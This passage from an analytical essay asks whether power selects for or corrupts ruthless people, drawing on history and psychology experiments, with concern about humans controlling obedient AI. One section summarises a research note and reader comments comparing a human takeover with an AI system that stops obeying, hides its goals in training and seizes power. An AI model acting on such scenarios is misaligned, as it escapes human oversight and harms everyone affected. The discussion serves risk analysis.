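Tocqueville contrasted the French nobility with the English gentry, who governed their counties as unpaid magistrates, sat in the Commons with lawyers and merchants, and paid taxes. His claim that in the eighteenth century tax privileges went to the poor in England and the rich in France was too favorable to England. Peter Mathias and Patrick O'Brien showed in 1976 that the British government took a larger share of its people's income than the French government did, mostly through taxes on everyday goods such as beer.

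Later historians have also revised his picture of France. Nobles did pay some direct taxes, such as the *vingtième*, introduced in 1749, though often less than they owed. Only a small minority lived at court. Robert Forster's *The Nobility of Toulouse in the Eighteenth Century* (1960) found landowners who lived near their estates and managed them carefully, and Guy Chaussinand-Nogaret argued in 1976 that many nobles were energetic investors in mines and ironworks. If these historians are right, the nobles' absence explains less than Tocqueville thought.

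His point about duties has held up better. John Markoff's *The Abolition of Feudalism* (1996) analysed the grievance lists that communities drew up in 1789. Peasants often asked for taxes to be reformed but lords' dues to be abolished. Markoff connects this difference with whether peasants thought they got anything in return for the payments.

The historian Harold James argues in Project Syndicate that aristocrats owed their power to their role in war, and that their rule lost its legitimacy when they retired to life at court. This is too simple for France, where nobles still held most officers' posts in 1789. A 1781 rule had reserved most new commissions for men with four generations of nobility. By then peasants probably saw these posts as one more privilege.

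The French nobles faced consequences much sooner than the Highland landlords did. The National Assembly began to abolish feudal dues in August 1789 and abolished noble titles in 1790. Revolutionary courts executed roughly 1,200 nobles, about one in a hundred, and many others lost land. The nobles could not prevent this because they still depended on the people they had offended, including the soldiers who refused to defend the old order. An elite with obedient AI could keep equally one-sided privileges without that vulnerability.

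The Countess of Sutherland saw some of this for herself while her husband was British ambassador in Paris from 1790 to 1792. He belonged to the governing class that Tocqueville admired for taking part in public life, but serving the public in London did not make the couple answerable to their tenants in the far north, and they cleared Sutherland twenty years later.

### Reich, Lasch and the successful

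In 1991 the economist Robert Reich, who later became US Secretary of Labor, published an essay called "Secession of the Successful" in the *New York Times Magazine*. He argued that the best-paid fifth of Americans were quietly withdrawing from the rest of the country. Because they sold ideas and expertise worldwide, their income depended less on whether their neighbours prospered. They were moving to suburbs with their own good schools and parks, and paying for private guards and clubs instead of public services.

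Reich supported this with figures showing that households with incomes below $10,000 gave 5.5% of their income to charity, while those above $100,000 gave 2.9%. Russell James and Deanna Sharpe found in 2007 that a small group of very committed givers accounted for most of the poor households' high average, so the figures are weak evidence of how much the typical rich or poor person gives.

The evidence that people have moved apart by income is stronger. Sean Reardon and Kendra Bischoff found that 65% of families in large American metropolitan areas lived in middle-income neighbourhoods in 1970, compared with 42% in 2009. The rest lived in distinctly richer or poorer areas. Incomes also became more unequal over those years, which would have caused part of this change even if nobody had wanted to live apart.

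The historian Christopher Lasch took the argument further in *The Revolt of the Elites* (1995). He wrote that wealthy families had once been rooted in particular towns and felt obliged to pay for libraries, hospitals and parks. The new elite of managers and professionals, he argued, moved wherever their careers took them and felt they owed nobody anything, because they believed they had earned their position by talent. Lasch was describing a change in character, or at least in how successful people see themselves. But he offered little quantitative evidence, and the old families' gifts often came from fortunes made by breaking strikes.

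Reich's and Lasch's professionals still needed other people, including nurses, drivers, builders and customers, and a state to enforce their contracts. Their withdrawal might still have prepared them for a time when they no longer needed others. People who know few workers may find it easier to do without them, though nobody has shown this.

### Próspera

Some investors have tried to withdraw from the state. In 2013 Honduras passed a law that allowed private zones with their own regulations, taxes and courts. An American company founded one of them, Próspera, on the Caribbean island of Roatán. Its backers include a fund supported by PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. Próspera's charter lets the company appoint four of the nine members of the governing council. Decisions need six votes, so the company can block any decision.

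In 2022 the Honduran Congress unanimously repealed the law. The company brought a claim against Honduras before an international tribunal for nearly $11 billion, about two-thirds of the government's yearly budget at the time. In 2024 the Honduran Supreme Court declared such zones unconstitutional, but Próspera kept operating and maintained that its legal rights survived.

The repeal, the court ruling and the claim are documented, but the zone's possible effects on its neighbours are more speculative. People in Crawfish Rock, the village next to it, have said they fear losing their land, and the company has said it will never ask the government to expropriate anyone.

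Próspera is far from independent because it needs Honduran builders and staff, outside investors and a tribunal whose rulings other governments respect. Its founders also say they want to attract residents, so they have a reason to treat people well that Stafford lacked. But a resident who dislikes the company's decisions can do little except leave. Honduras could challenge the arrangement only because it still had a legislature and courts, and the company's claim shows how expensive a challenge might be.

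### The man who worried about his guards

The story most relevant to AI is also the least well documented. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff wrote in 2018 that he had accepted a large fee to speak about the future of technology at a private resort. His audience turned out to be five extremely rich men who wanted to know how to survive a collapse of society, which they called "the event". One of them, who had nearly finished building a bunker, asked, "How do I maintain authority over my security force after the event?"

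The men had understood that money would be worthless by then and that armed guards could take over. Rushkoff says they considered locking up the food with combinations only they knew, or making the guards wear disciplinary collars. They also wondered whether robots could serve as guards, if someone built them in time. He advised them to treat their guards well now, so the guards would have a reason to be loyal later.

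Rushkoff is the only source for this conversation. He did not name the men, and he has since built a book around the story, *Survival of the Richest* (2022), so the details deserve caution. There is better evidence that some rich people make such preparations. Thiel became a citizen of New Zealand in 2011 after spending only twelve days there, and later bought a large property there. It is unclear how common this is. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, told the *New Yorker* in 2017 that he guessed more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had bought some kind of insurance against disaster.

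Even if Rushkoff reported every word correctly, five men are too few to show what rich people in general want. The question also doesn't prove that wealth had corrupted the man who asked it, since anyone who expected society to collapse might worry about armed strangers in the house. But he described a real problem. He would have to share his food with human guards and win their trust, and obedient machines would let him protect it without doing either.

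## Whether the people who gain such power are worse than average

The man who wanted to keep control of his guards may have thought about people that way before he had any money, and that attitude may have helped him get rich. If ruthlessness helps people gain power, the powerful can be more ruthless than average even if power changes nobody. From outside, this selection looks like corruption, because most people learn what a ruler is like only after he starts to rule.

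### How a rare trait becomes common among winners

Suppose that 1% of people are ruthless and that ruthlessness makes someone ten times as likely to reach the top. In a population of 100,000, if one in a hundred of the 1,000 ruthless people succeeds and one in a thousand of the 99,000 others does, 10 ruthless people and 99 others reach the top. About 9% of those who succeed are then ruthless. By Bayes' rule, if a fraction p of people have a trait that makes success k times as likely, the fraction of successful people who have it is kp / (kp + 1 − p).

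These 109 winners are nine times as likely to be ruthless as their neighbours, and an observer might wrongly conclude that power had corrupted them. But 91% of the winners are not ruthless, so even when ruthlessness gives people a large advantage, most powerful people are ordinary in this respect.

The share of ruthless people rises quickly if people have to win more than once. If they had the same advantage in a second contest among the winners, about half of the new winners would be ruthless. Sharing power among several people doesn't necessarily help. Ten people drawn at random from the first set of winners would include at least one ruthless person about 62% of the time, and how much that mattered would depend on whether the other nine could stop him.

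The tenfold advantage is invented, and nobody has measured the real one for rulers. Researchers have measured something similar for people much lower down.

### Cheating students in India and Denmark

Hanna and Wang (2014), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, asked 669 final-year students in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times in private and write down the results. Higher numbers paid more, so students could earn extra by lying. The researchers couldn't detect lies about individual rolls, but honest totals average 147 points, and about a third of the students reported totals that an honest person would reach less than 1% of the time.

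Students whose dice-game totals were above the median were 6.3 percentage points more likely to want a government job. That estimate is only weakly significant, but the statistical evidence is stronger when the analysis uses the full range of scores. Students who kept more money for themselves instead of giving it to charity also preferred government jobs. To check whether the dice game reflected real behavior, Hanna and Wang gave it to 165 government nurses whose attendance had been checked in surprise inspections. Nurses with higher totals were about 7 percentage points more likely to be absent from work while being paid.

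Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2015), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, found that students in Denmark who wanted to work in public administration cheated less than their peers. They had 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen guess the result of a die roll, see the result, and then report what they had guessed. Students who ranked public administration among their top two careers cheated about 36% of the time, compared with 46% for the others.

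The difference probably comes from what each job offers. Danish public jobs pay less than private ones, and the students who cared most about pay cheated more and preferred the private sector. When Barfort and colleagues asked the students to choose between jobs at various imaginary salaries, higher public pay attracted more of the dishonest ones. In India, a government job can bring in bribes. But Russian students who wanted government careers also cheated less than their classmates, so corrupt governments don't always attract cheats.

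Neither experiment followed students into office, and wanting a junior post is very different from wanting to rule. But if positions attract people who want what those positions offer, control over obedient AI should worry us, because it offers vast wealth as well as command over others. It would lack the modest pay that seems to keep dishonest Danes out of the civil service.

### Dark personality traits among leaders

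Psychologists who study the personalities of people in power often look at the "dark tetrad" of Machiavellianism (manipulating people for one's own ends), narcissism (self-importance and a need for admiration), psychopathy (callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt) and sadism (pleasure in other people's suffering). Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, call people "malevolent" if they score very high on at least some of these traits. They argue that such people often rise to power because they are obsessed with gaining it and may be better at doing so.

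Studies have found only weak links between leadership and narcissism or psychopathy. Emily Grijalva and colleagues combined earlier studies in 2015 and found a correlation of about 0.16 between narcissism and becoming a leader, which narcissists' greater extraversion explained. Karen Landay and colleagues did the same for psychopathy in 2019 and found a correlation of only about 0.07. In a more famous 2010 study, Paul Babiak and colleagues rated about 4% of 203 managers and executives as psychopathic, compared with roughly 1% of the public. But companies had picked these managers for a development programme, and 4% of 203 is only eight people.

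Small correlations can still matter at the very top. Suppose personality and success both followed a bell curve, and the correlations held all the way up to a position that one person in a million reaches. The most narcissistic 1% of the population would then hold about 6% of those positions, and the most psychopathic 1% a little over 2%. Both figures are well short of the tenfold advantage in the example, and they rest on a long extrapolation, since most of the people in these studies were ordinary managers or students working in groups.

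The studies may also miss the people who matter most. Althaus and Baumann point out that most measures rely on interviews or questionnaires, which a clever person can fool. Psychiatrists mainly diagnose people who have committed crimes or can't cope with their lives. A callous person who is patient and charming has no reason to see a psychiatrist and has much to gain by seeming kind.

Althaus and Baumann's own case rests mainly on dictators. Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged from piano wire and, by Albert Speer's account, watched the film of it repeatedly. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torture, and Mao enjoyed watching it. Althaus and Baumann admit that this evidence is weak because historians look harder for cruelty in rulers who did great harm. Political instability and extreme ideologies may also explain much of the killing. They add that some autocrats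 seem to have been better people, such as the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, Mikhail Gorbachev, and Juan Carlos I of Spain.

Personality probably matters more when fewer people can stop a ruler. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. Economic growth often changed after an autocrat died, for better or worse, but they found no clear effect in democracies. A holder of obedient AI would face fewer limits than any of these autocrats, so even a modest chance that the holder is a sadist would be serious. A sadist would want to hurt people even if he had no other use for them, while a merely selfish holder might just neglect them.

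### What a seizure of power says about the person

Using AI to seize power would itself be evidence about a person's character. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares a person who takes over the world using obedient AI with an AI system that stops obeying and takes over by itself. Davidson thinks the average AI system would have better values than the average person, because evolution and everyday life often reward selfishness in people, whereas developers reward AI systems for being helpful and honest and can watch them much more closely.

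An average person wouldn't take over the world, and an average AI system might not either. Suppose we scored people and AI systems on how well they would treat everyone else if they ruled. People average 50, with a standard deviation of 10. AI systems average 60, but we know so little about future ones that their standard deviation is 25. If only those who score below 30 would seize power, the average human usurper would score about 26 and the average AI usurper about 18. In this example, the AI systems that took over would be worse than the people who did, even though AI systems are better on average.

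Davidson argues that this effect is weaker than it looks, because whether someone seizes power depends mostly on how far they respect the law and other people's rights, and only partly on what they want to achieve. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the system accept human control, but the system might still have fairly good aims. The same reasoning applies to human usurpers, since a well-meaning person with no respect for rules might take over to save the world. Davidson nevertheless expects a human usurper to be self-obsessed and to have strong dark traits, and he thinks people are more likely than AI systems to act from sadism or revenge. He also thinks a person would be more likely to make catastrophic mistakes, unless they took the AI's advice.

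In what he calls a "rough research note", he leans towards the view that a human takeover would be worse. He concedes that future AI systems may be trained mostly on automated tasks that reward productivity, which could make them less kind than current ones.

LessWrong commenters on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* disagreed about nearly every step of its reasoning. One thought the arguments suggested that a human takeover would be better on average, though with a lot of uncertainty. Several said everything depends on how hard it is to give AI good values. If it is easy, an AI that took over would probably be fairly benign. If it is hard, a capable system would behave well during training whatever its real goals, so its good behaviour would be almost no evidence of how it would rule.

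Others thought an AI takeover was much more likely than a human one to kill everyone, since hardly any competent person wants humanity to die out. One reader replied that conquerors such as Hitler spared people partly because they needed them, and that Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone with a machine. Another answered that most of what people want once they are comfortable involves other people, whether they want love or want everyone to cower. This is a reason to expect survivors, particularly under a narcissist, who needs admirers, but it doesn't give much reason to think they would be treated well. A narcissist might also replace human admirers with AI companions.

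The strongest reply to Davidson was that the world could recover more easily from a human ruler than from an AI, because the human could die or other people could change his mind. Someone objected that the ruler would ask a superintelligence how to prevent both. If he succeeded, the outcome would depend even more on his original character.

These readers were comparing obedient AI in bad hands with AI that obeys nobody. Even if Davidson is right that a person who seized power would be worse than the average person, how much worse is a guess.

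### Whether AI would reward different people

Some people who consider AI-enabled coups a serious risk doubt that ruthlessness would help as much as it used to. Past dictators had to outmanoeuvre rivals, frighten subordinates and hold together a following. Someone taking power through AI might mainly need to understand the technology and see early how much would depend on it. If ruthlessness only doubled a person's chances, about 2% of the winners in the earlier example would be ruthless instead of 9%. People with that foresight might also better appreciate what was at stake.

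This seems right about manipulation, since nobody has to charm or frighten an obedient machine. It is less convincing about the willingness to dominate. Many people could understand the technology, but only those prepared to use it against everyone else would take power with it. Making a seizure easier might even strengthen this selection, because people who were willing to dominate but lacked the skill to lead a movement could now succeed.

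### Heirs, elected leaders, founders and usurpers

How strongly selection favors ruthless people depends on how they gain power. An heir gets it by birth, so there is little reason to expect him to be more ruthless than anyone else with his family and upbringing. The economists Timothy Besley and Marta Reynal-Querol found that, among countries whose leaders faced weak constraints, those with hereditary leaders had faster economic growth. That may be because hereditary rulers want to leave something to their children, and it is weak evidence about their character. An heir's character is also hard to predict. Marcus Aurelius, who came to the throne by adoption, was succeeded by his own son Commodus, who was notoriously cruel.

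Unlike the subjects of a hereditary ruler, voters can reject a candidate who frightens them. But they see only what candidates show them, and campaigns favour people who crave attention. An elected leader who then used AI to escape the limits on his office would have been selected a second time, by a process that favours people who don't mind breaking rules. These two selection effects matter because nonplus estimates that heads of government account for a much larger share of the risk than company leaders do.

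A company founder has to persuade investors, take risks and outlast partners, none of which requires cruelty. AI may add another selection effect. People who think the technology is too dangerous to build don't found companies to build it, or they leave, so those who remain tend to be confident either that it is safe or that they will handle it better than their rivals. Some of them may be sincere and even right, but it is worrying when someone who can't be removed from power is confident that they are the best person to hold it.

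Of these routes to power, usurpation provides the strongest evidence about character, because a usurper has shown that he will take power without permission. That evidence still isn't conclusive. In April 1974 a group of Portuguese army officers overthrew a dictatorship, and the country held free elections a year later. Unlike a dictator, such officers gave up power. Someone who both seizes control of AI and keeps it is much more likely to be dangerous.

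Someone who stole control of an AI system would be similar to a usurper. One reader of Davidson's essay pointed out that if AI companies guard their systems badly, the people who end up controlling them may be those willing and able to break into a large company or a government. Better security would therefore make theft rarer and probably improve the character of whoever ends up in control.

In the past, succession limited the damage a bad ruler could do. Within weeks of Stalin's death in 1953, the men he had promoted announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. Althaus and Baumann imagine a Stalin with obedient AI and the technology to live indefinitely. Such a ruler would never have a successor, so the contest that brought him to power would decide who ruled from then on.

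## Whether holding power changes a person's character

Ruthless people may be more likely to win control of AI, but a decent person could also win it and might then change over years of being obeyed. Writers claimed that power changed masters in this way long before psychologists began testing the idea on students.

### Masters and husbands

In Query XVIII of his *Notes on the State of Virginia*, Thomas Jefferson argued that slavery damaged the masters as well as the slaves. He described a parent raging at a slave while a child looks on. The child then treats smaller slaves the same way, gets daily practice in tyranny and grows up marked by it. Only a "prodigy", he wrote, could keep his manners and morals in such a household. He also thought masters became idle, since in a warm climate nobody who can make someone else work will work himself.

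Jefferson enslaved more than six hundred people over his lifetime and freed very few, so he was describing his own class and probably his own home. That makes him a credible witness, because he had good reason to think well of slaveholders. But he didn't compare them with similar people who owned nobody, and understanding what owning people did to a man evidently didn't lead him to stop.

John Stuart Mill, in *The Subjection of Women* (1869), made a similar argument about husbands, who had legal authority over their wives. He wrote that a boy learns early to believe he is superior to half of humanity, though he has done nothing to earn it. Mill compared this to the pride of a hereditary king, and thought it obvious that power over vassals had made feudal lords worse. He allowed that authority over a wife could teach patience to a man whose conscience and affections were already strong, and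 that undeserved privilege makes a few people humbler.

Mill's argument combines two of the claims people make when they say power corrupts. He thought that power over a wife drew out selfishness a man might otherwise never have developed, which is a change of character. He also thought it let a man indulge faults he had to repress among his equals, who would resist him. This doesn't require his character to change, only that he faces no penalty. Mill thought most people keep encroaching on anyone who yields until that person has to resist. People living under someone with an obedient army could not resist, so on Mill's account nothing would stop the encroachment.

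### Approach and inhibition

Psychologists have most often explained such effects with the theory in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, 2003). It proposes that people with more power get more rewards and freedom, which makes them more inclined to go after what they want. People with less power face more threats, punishment and social constraint, so they watch for danger and hold back. The theory therefore predicts that powerful people will feel better, notice rewards more, think more automatically and act with less restraint.

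A holder of obedient AI would have more rewards and fewer threats than anyone else, so the theory predicts very little restraint. But acting with less restraint doesn't necessarily mean becoming worse, because an unrestrained person does more of whatever they already wanted to do, including kind things. The theory also ties restraint to present circumstances, so someone who lost power and faced threats again should become cautious again. Jefferson's spoiled child, by contrast, would presumably still have a terrible temper after losing the estate.

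*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a review in *Psychological Bulletin*, lists problems with the theory, including conflicting results and uncertainty about how power produces its effects and whether it changes people's thoughts or feelings first.

### Managers with a little power

The psychologist David Kipnis ran one of the earliest experiments on the effects of power in 1972. He had 28 business students manage workers they believed were in another building. Half of the students could raise or cut the workers' pay and transfer them, while the others could only try to persuade them. The workers did not exist, and every manager received reports of satisfactory output.

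*Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) describes an experiment in which some managers had extra powers over workers. These managers relied on persuasion alone in only 32 of 198 attempts to influence workers. The other managers always used persuasion because they had no other means. More interestingly, the managers with extra powers rated the workers lower afterwards and were much less likely to credit the workers' effort to the workers' own motivation. Only 35% of them wanted to meet a worker for a coffee or a Coke, compared with 79% of the other managers.

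Each group had fourteen people, so the difference was five against eleven, and a few different answers would have changed the result a good deal. Part of the change in judgement may also have been reasonable. A manager who offers a raise and then sees good work can suppose the raise produced it, whereas a manager who can't offer one has to credit the worker. Someone who pays or threatens everyone around them can't find out who would have helped anyway, and may come to think nobody would.

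MacLellan, then an undergraduate, could find no published replication of Kipnis's experiment in the four decades after it. In his own small pilot, managers with the extra powers used them in only one of sixteen attempts. He suggests that open use of power has become less acceptable at work, but sixteen attempts are too few to show it.

The World Economic Forum's *Why being in charge could be making you worse at your job* (2018) describes a study of managers in their real jobs over ten working days. On half of those days, the researchers had the managers do something designed to make them feel powerful, and the managers reported behaving more abusively towards colleagues on those days. This can't be because abusive people are more likely to gain power, since the researchers compared each manager's behaviour on different days. However, the managers were reporting on their own behaviour, and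 their actual authority was the same every day. The result is also poor evidence of lasting damage, because if feeling powerful had permanently changed the managers, they would have behaved about as badly on the ordinary days that followed.

### Whether power stops people seeing other points of view

Adam Galinsky and three colleagues reported in 2006 that power makes people worse at taking other people's perspective. In one experiment, they asked students to write about a time when they had power over someone, or when someone had power over them, and then to draw a capital E on their foreheads. About a third of those who wrote about having power drew the E so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them, compared with about one in eight of the others.

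In another experiment, 42 students wrote about power in the same way and then read about a bad restaurant meal. In the story, a colleague emailed the friend who had recommended the restaurant and called it "marvelous". The students knew this was sarcasm because they had read about the meal, but the friend had no way of telling. Students who had remembered having power were more likely to think the friend would notice the sarcasm.

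The restaurant experiment failed its one large test, in which several laboratories repeated it with 2,969 people. In the original, students who had remembered having power scored the remark's apparent sincerity at 3.74, and the others scored it at 4.84. In the repeat, the scores were practically the same, at 3.75 and 3.80. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a database of replications, records this as a failure. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the drawing task in person and online. Only the online American sample differed in the direction Galinsky had found, and the combined result was too imprecise to show whether power had any effect.

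An experiment by Jennifer Overbeck and Bernadette Park, which MacLellan also describes, points the other way. People who played professors in an email exchange remembered more about it than people who played students, perhaps because they felt responsible for the outcome. People have often used Galinsky's finding to explain why rulers stop caring about their subjects, but it is now too weak to support that explanation.

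### Leaders who took more than they thought right

Writing about a time you had power is a poor substitute for holding it, and participants may guess what the researchers expect and play along. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues avoided both problems by giving Swiss business students real control over other students' money.

In the first experiment, 162 randomly chosen students acted as leaders. Each made one anonymous decision about how to pay their followers, who had no say. A leader could leave the payments alone, give up a little to give the followers more, or take extra, which cost the followers more than the leader gained. Some leaders had one follower and others had three. Some leaders also had a fourth option, to take much more.

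| Leader's situation | Most the leader could gain | What each follower would then lose | Share of leaders taking extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 50 points | 60 points | 39% |
| Three followers, three options | 50 points | 20 points | 61% |
| One follower, four options | 150 points | 180 points | 59% |
| Three followers, four options | 150 points | 60 points | 78% |

In the second experiment, everyone first said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% approved of taking extra. The researchers announced this to the whole group and then appointed 168 leaders, who made fifteen decisions in three stages. All began with one follower. In the second stage, 72 leaders chosen at random got two more followers, and in the third they got the option of taking much more.

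Among leaders who had originally disapproved of taking extra, 47% of those whose power stayed the same never took extra in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those who gained power. The estimated chance that a leader would take extra in all five decisions of a stage rose from 20% to 25% to 39% for those who gained power, and stayed at around 14% for the rest.

This is the best laboratory evidence that power makes people behave worse, and it involved real money, about $59 per leader on average. It also shows that much bad conduct requires hardly any power. More than half of the leaders who never had more than one follower broke the rule they had endorsed shortly before. These results mostly fit Glaucon's prediction in *The Republic* that anyone safe from punishment would act unjustly. But 13 of the 67 leaders who gained power after disapproving of taking extra refused to take it ten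 times in a row, though nobody would have known which leader had taken the money.

Bendahan and colleagues think that power reduces the guilt people feel about breaking a norm. The payoffs allow a simpler explanation in which nobody changes. The researchers kept the followers' combined loss constant when a leader had three followers instead of one, so each follower lost only a third as much. A leader who takes extra whenever they gain more than any one person loses would refuse with one follower and accept with three. A leader who feels a fixed amount of guilt, worth about 100 points, whatever they take would refuse a gain of 50 and accept a gain of 150.

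If 39% of leaders always took extra, 22% followed the rule about individual losses and 20% weighed the gain against a fixed amount of guilt, then 81% would take extra in the last row of the table. The actual figure was 78%. The results can therefore be explained without a change of character, though this doesn't prove that the leaders stayed the same.

A later experiment varied the same two elements of power and also measured how leaders reasoned about moral problems. Having more followers made their reasoning less principled, while having more options let them take more but did not affect their reasoning. If that holds up, responsibility for more people can change how a leader thinks, but discretion mainly gives the leader an opportunity to take more.

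### Whether good character protects people

Sturm and Antonakis (2013), in *Interpersonal Power*, point out that power can change people but can also free them to express who they already are. Some experiments support the second effect. In 2001 Serena Chen and two colleagues seated students in a professor's chair or the visitor's chair opposite, and asked them to divide some work between themselves and an absent partner. In the professor's chair, students who usually thought of relationships as exchanges gave the partner more of the work. Those who usually thought about other people's needs took more of it themselves.

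*Does Power Corrupt or Enable?*, a 2012 paper by Katherine DeCelles and colleagues, found that the effect of power on selfishness depended on moral identity, or how important being moral is to a person's sense of self. After measuring students' moral identity, the researchers had them write about either having power or an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to ten points from a shared pool that would be worth nothing if people took too much. Students who wrote about an ordinary day took roughly 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. Among those who wrote about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one about 5.5. In a survey of 173 working adults, feeling powerful was associated with more selfish conduct at work only among those with a weak moral identity.

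These findings are encouraging because they suggest that power makes good people behave better. But Bendahan and colleagues expected honesty to protect their leaders from corruption, and it didn't. Students who scored high on a personality measure of honesty took less at the start, but gaining power pushed them towards taking more, much as it did the others. Power affected leaders with high testosterone more than twice as strongly as those with low testosterone. Only 72 leaders gained power, though, so this difference could easily be due to chance. Honesty and moral identity are different measures, so the experiments don't flatly contradict each other. Where they disagree, the one with real power and larger sums probably deserves more weight.

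Two papers co-written by Diederik Stapel should carry no weight in the case that power corrupts. Stapel admitted in 2011 that he had invented data for many studies, and journals have retracted 58 of his papers. The well-known *Power Increases Hypocrisy* (2010), by Joris Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky, reported that people who had been thinking about power condemned cheating more strongly but cheated more. It does not appear to be among the retracted papers. A 2009 paper by Lammers, Janka Stoker and Stapel distinguished power over others from freedom from other people's influence. Researchers who repeated that work found none of its effects on people's readiness to act and only part of its effects on stereotyping, at a much smaller size.

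A person who controlled AI-generated wealth and coercive power would have both power over others and freedom from them, and the two may affect character differently. *Power corrupts, but control doesn't* links aggression and exploitation to power over other people, but not to control over one's own life. If so, a person who used AI only to be independent of others would be less likely to become aggressive or exploitative than one who used it to command them.

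### Combining the experiments

Zhang and Wei (2023) combined results from 132 samples and found that people with more power behaved more unethically, while people with more status, meaning respect from others, behaved less unethically. In one experiment, people in a role with power but no status chose more demeaning tasks for a partner, such as barking like a dog, than people in roles with any other combination of power and status. A usurper who was feared but not respected would be in a similar position.

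Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined 106 results from 14,871 people and found that briefly making people feel powerful had no significant overall effect on how much they helped others. The effect depended on whether others could see the behaviour, so reputation may account for some of it. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) reports that giving people power increased their helpfulness more than giving them status did, even when helping did not improve their own standing.

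These findings are compatible if power makes people more willing to break rules without making them less willing to help. A ruler might both build hospitals and imprison critics. But many of the studies of unethical behaviour may have compared people who already had power with people who didn't, and the same pattern could appear if people who break rules are more likely to gain power.

Real authority may also restrain people in a way that merely feeling powerful does not. *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power* (Wei and Jiao, 2025) combined 261 results from 154 papers. Actual power made people feel powerful, which made them act more freely, but it also directly made them more cautious. Perhaps they were cautious because they knew others would hold them responsible. Someone who controlled obedient AI would feel powerful without much of that responsibility, and so would lose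 that reason for caution. This is a guess, since none of the studies included anyone in such a position.

### Why the Stanford prison experiment shows so little

The most famous study of power is one of the weakest. In August 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo recruited 24 male students for a mock prison in a basement at Stanford University and randomly made some of them guards and others prisoners. The guards made prisoners do push-ups, restricted their use of the toilet and made them sleep on concrete. Zimbardo ended the experiment after six days instead of the planned fourteen. He concluded that the situation had turned ordinary young men into tyrants.

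In *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019), Thibault Le Texier used the project's archives and interviews with former participants to show that the experimenters influenced how the guards behaved. They told the guards in advance how to treat the prisoners and took many of the harsh rules from an earlier student project. They also let the guards believe that only the prisoners were being studied, and that the guards were assistants whose job was to produce the right conditions. In one recording, the student acting as warden urges a reluctant guard to be tougher.

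The Stanford Prison Experiment also had no comparison group in which guards weren't instructed how to treat prisoners, and its advertisement may have attracted unusual people. Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland found in 2007 that an advertisement for a "study of prison life" drew more aggressive and authoritarian volunteers than the same advertisement without the words "of prison life". Scientific American's *An Important but Rarely Discussed Lesson of the Stanford Prison Experiment* argues that power does not corrupt everyone equally. Even by Zimbardo's account, only about a third of the guards were cruel.

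For a BBC programme in 2001, Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam put fifteen men in another mock prison and did not tell the guards how to behave. The guards were uneasy about their authority and never agreed on how to use it. The prisoners united, broke out, and joined the guards in a self-governing commune. When the commune began to fail, some of the men planned a much harsher regime, and the researchers stopped the study after eight days. Zimbardo reasonably objected that people behave differently on television. But the guards' behaviour would be hard to explain if authority alone were enough to make people cruel.

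Neither study is a good model of someone who holds concentrated power. The Stanford guards worked on a project that someone else ran, so they were closer to the soldiers and police whom obedient AI would replace. Zimbardo, who was in charge, played the prison's superintendent. He later said he had become so absorbed in the role that he didn't see what was happening until Christina Maslach, a psychologist he was dating, told him it was wrong.

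### Years in office

Evidence from governments covers years of holding power. In *The Dictator Effect* (2015), Kostadis Papaioannou and Jan Luiten van Zanden found that countries whose leaders had been in power longer tended to have slower growth and worse institutions, particularly in the young states of Africa and the Near East. They think dictators become more autocratic over time and so do more damage.

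Statistics on long-serving leaders can't easily show whether long rule causes bad institutions. A leader who weakens the courts and the press will be harder to remove, so bad institutions may also lengthen a leader's rule. Long-serving rulers also grow old, and their decline may have little to do with power.

Decio Coviello and Stefano Gagliarducci avoided much of this problem in *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement* (2017), a study of Italian mayors. They compared towns where the mayor had barely won another term with towns where the mayor had barely lost, because the outcome of such close elections is nearly a matter of luck. They also used a 1990s reform that limited mayors to two terms but didn't count terms already served, so some mayors could stay longer than others.

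An extra term in office led to worse deals on public works. Fewer firms bid for contracts, the winning firms offered the town smaller discounts, and local firms and previous winners got more of the work. Coviello and Gagliarducci think the most likely reason is that officials and a few favoured firms gradually learned to collude.

This is good evidence that time in power worsens conduct, but it doesn't require any change in the mayor's character. Collusion takes time because a mayor has to find out which contractors will keep quiet, and they have to find out what he wants. A mayor who would have accepted a favour on his first day may not be offered one until his sixth year.

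### Changed character or learned opportunity

Taking power away would help show whether it had changed people's character or they had only learned what power let them do, because only a change of character should last after the power is gone. None of the experiments described above gave people power, removed it and then tested them again. The closest thing to such a test is the finding that the managers did better on their ordinary days, which shows a temporary effect.

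Yet acting on an opportunity may change a person's character. In another experiment, people said what they considered fair in three games, played the games for money a week later, and were then asked again. They had adjusted their principles to fit the role they had played and what they had done in it. Leaders who take money because nobody stops them may therefore come to believe that they deserve it. A good deal of corruption probably works this way. The change would be hard for the person to notice, since their past conduct looks fine by their new standard of fairness.

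People who hope to make concentrated power safe by choosing a good person to hold it need to know which explanation is right. If power only reveals character, careful testing of candidates might work, although Bendahan and colleagues' findings on honest students cast doubt on what questionnaires can detect. If power also changes character, those choosing would have to predict what the holder will be like after thirty years of being obeyed.

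### From students and mayors to people who control AI

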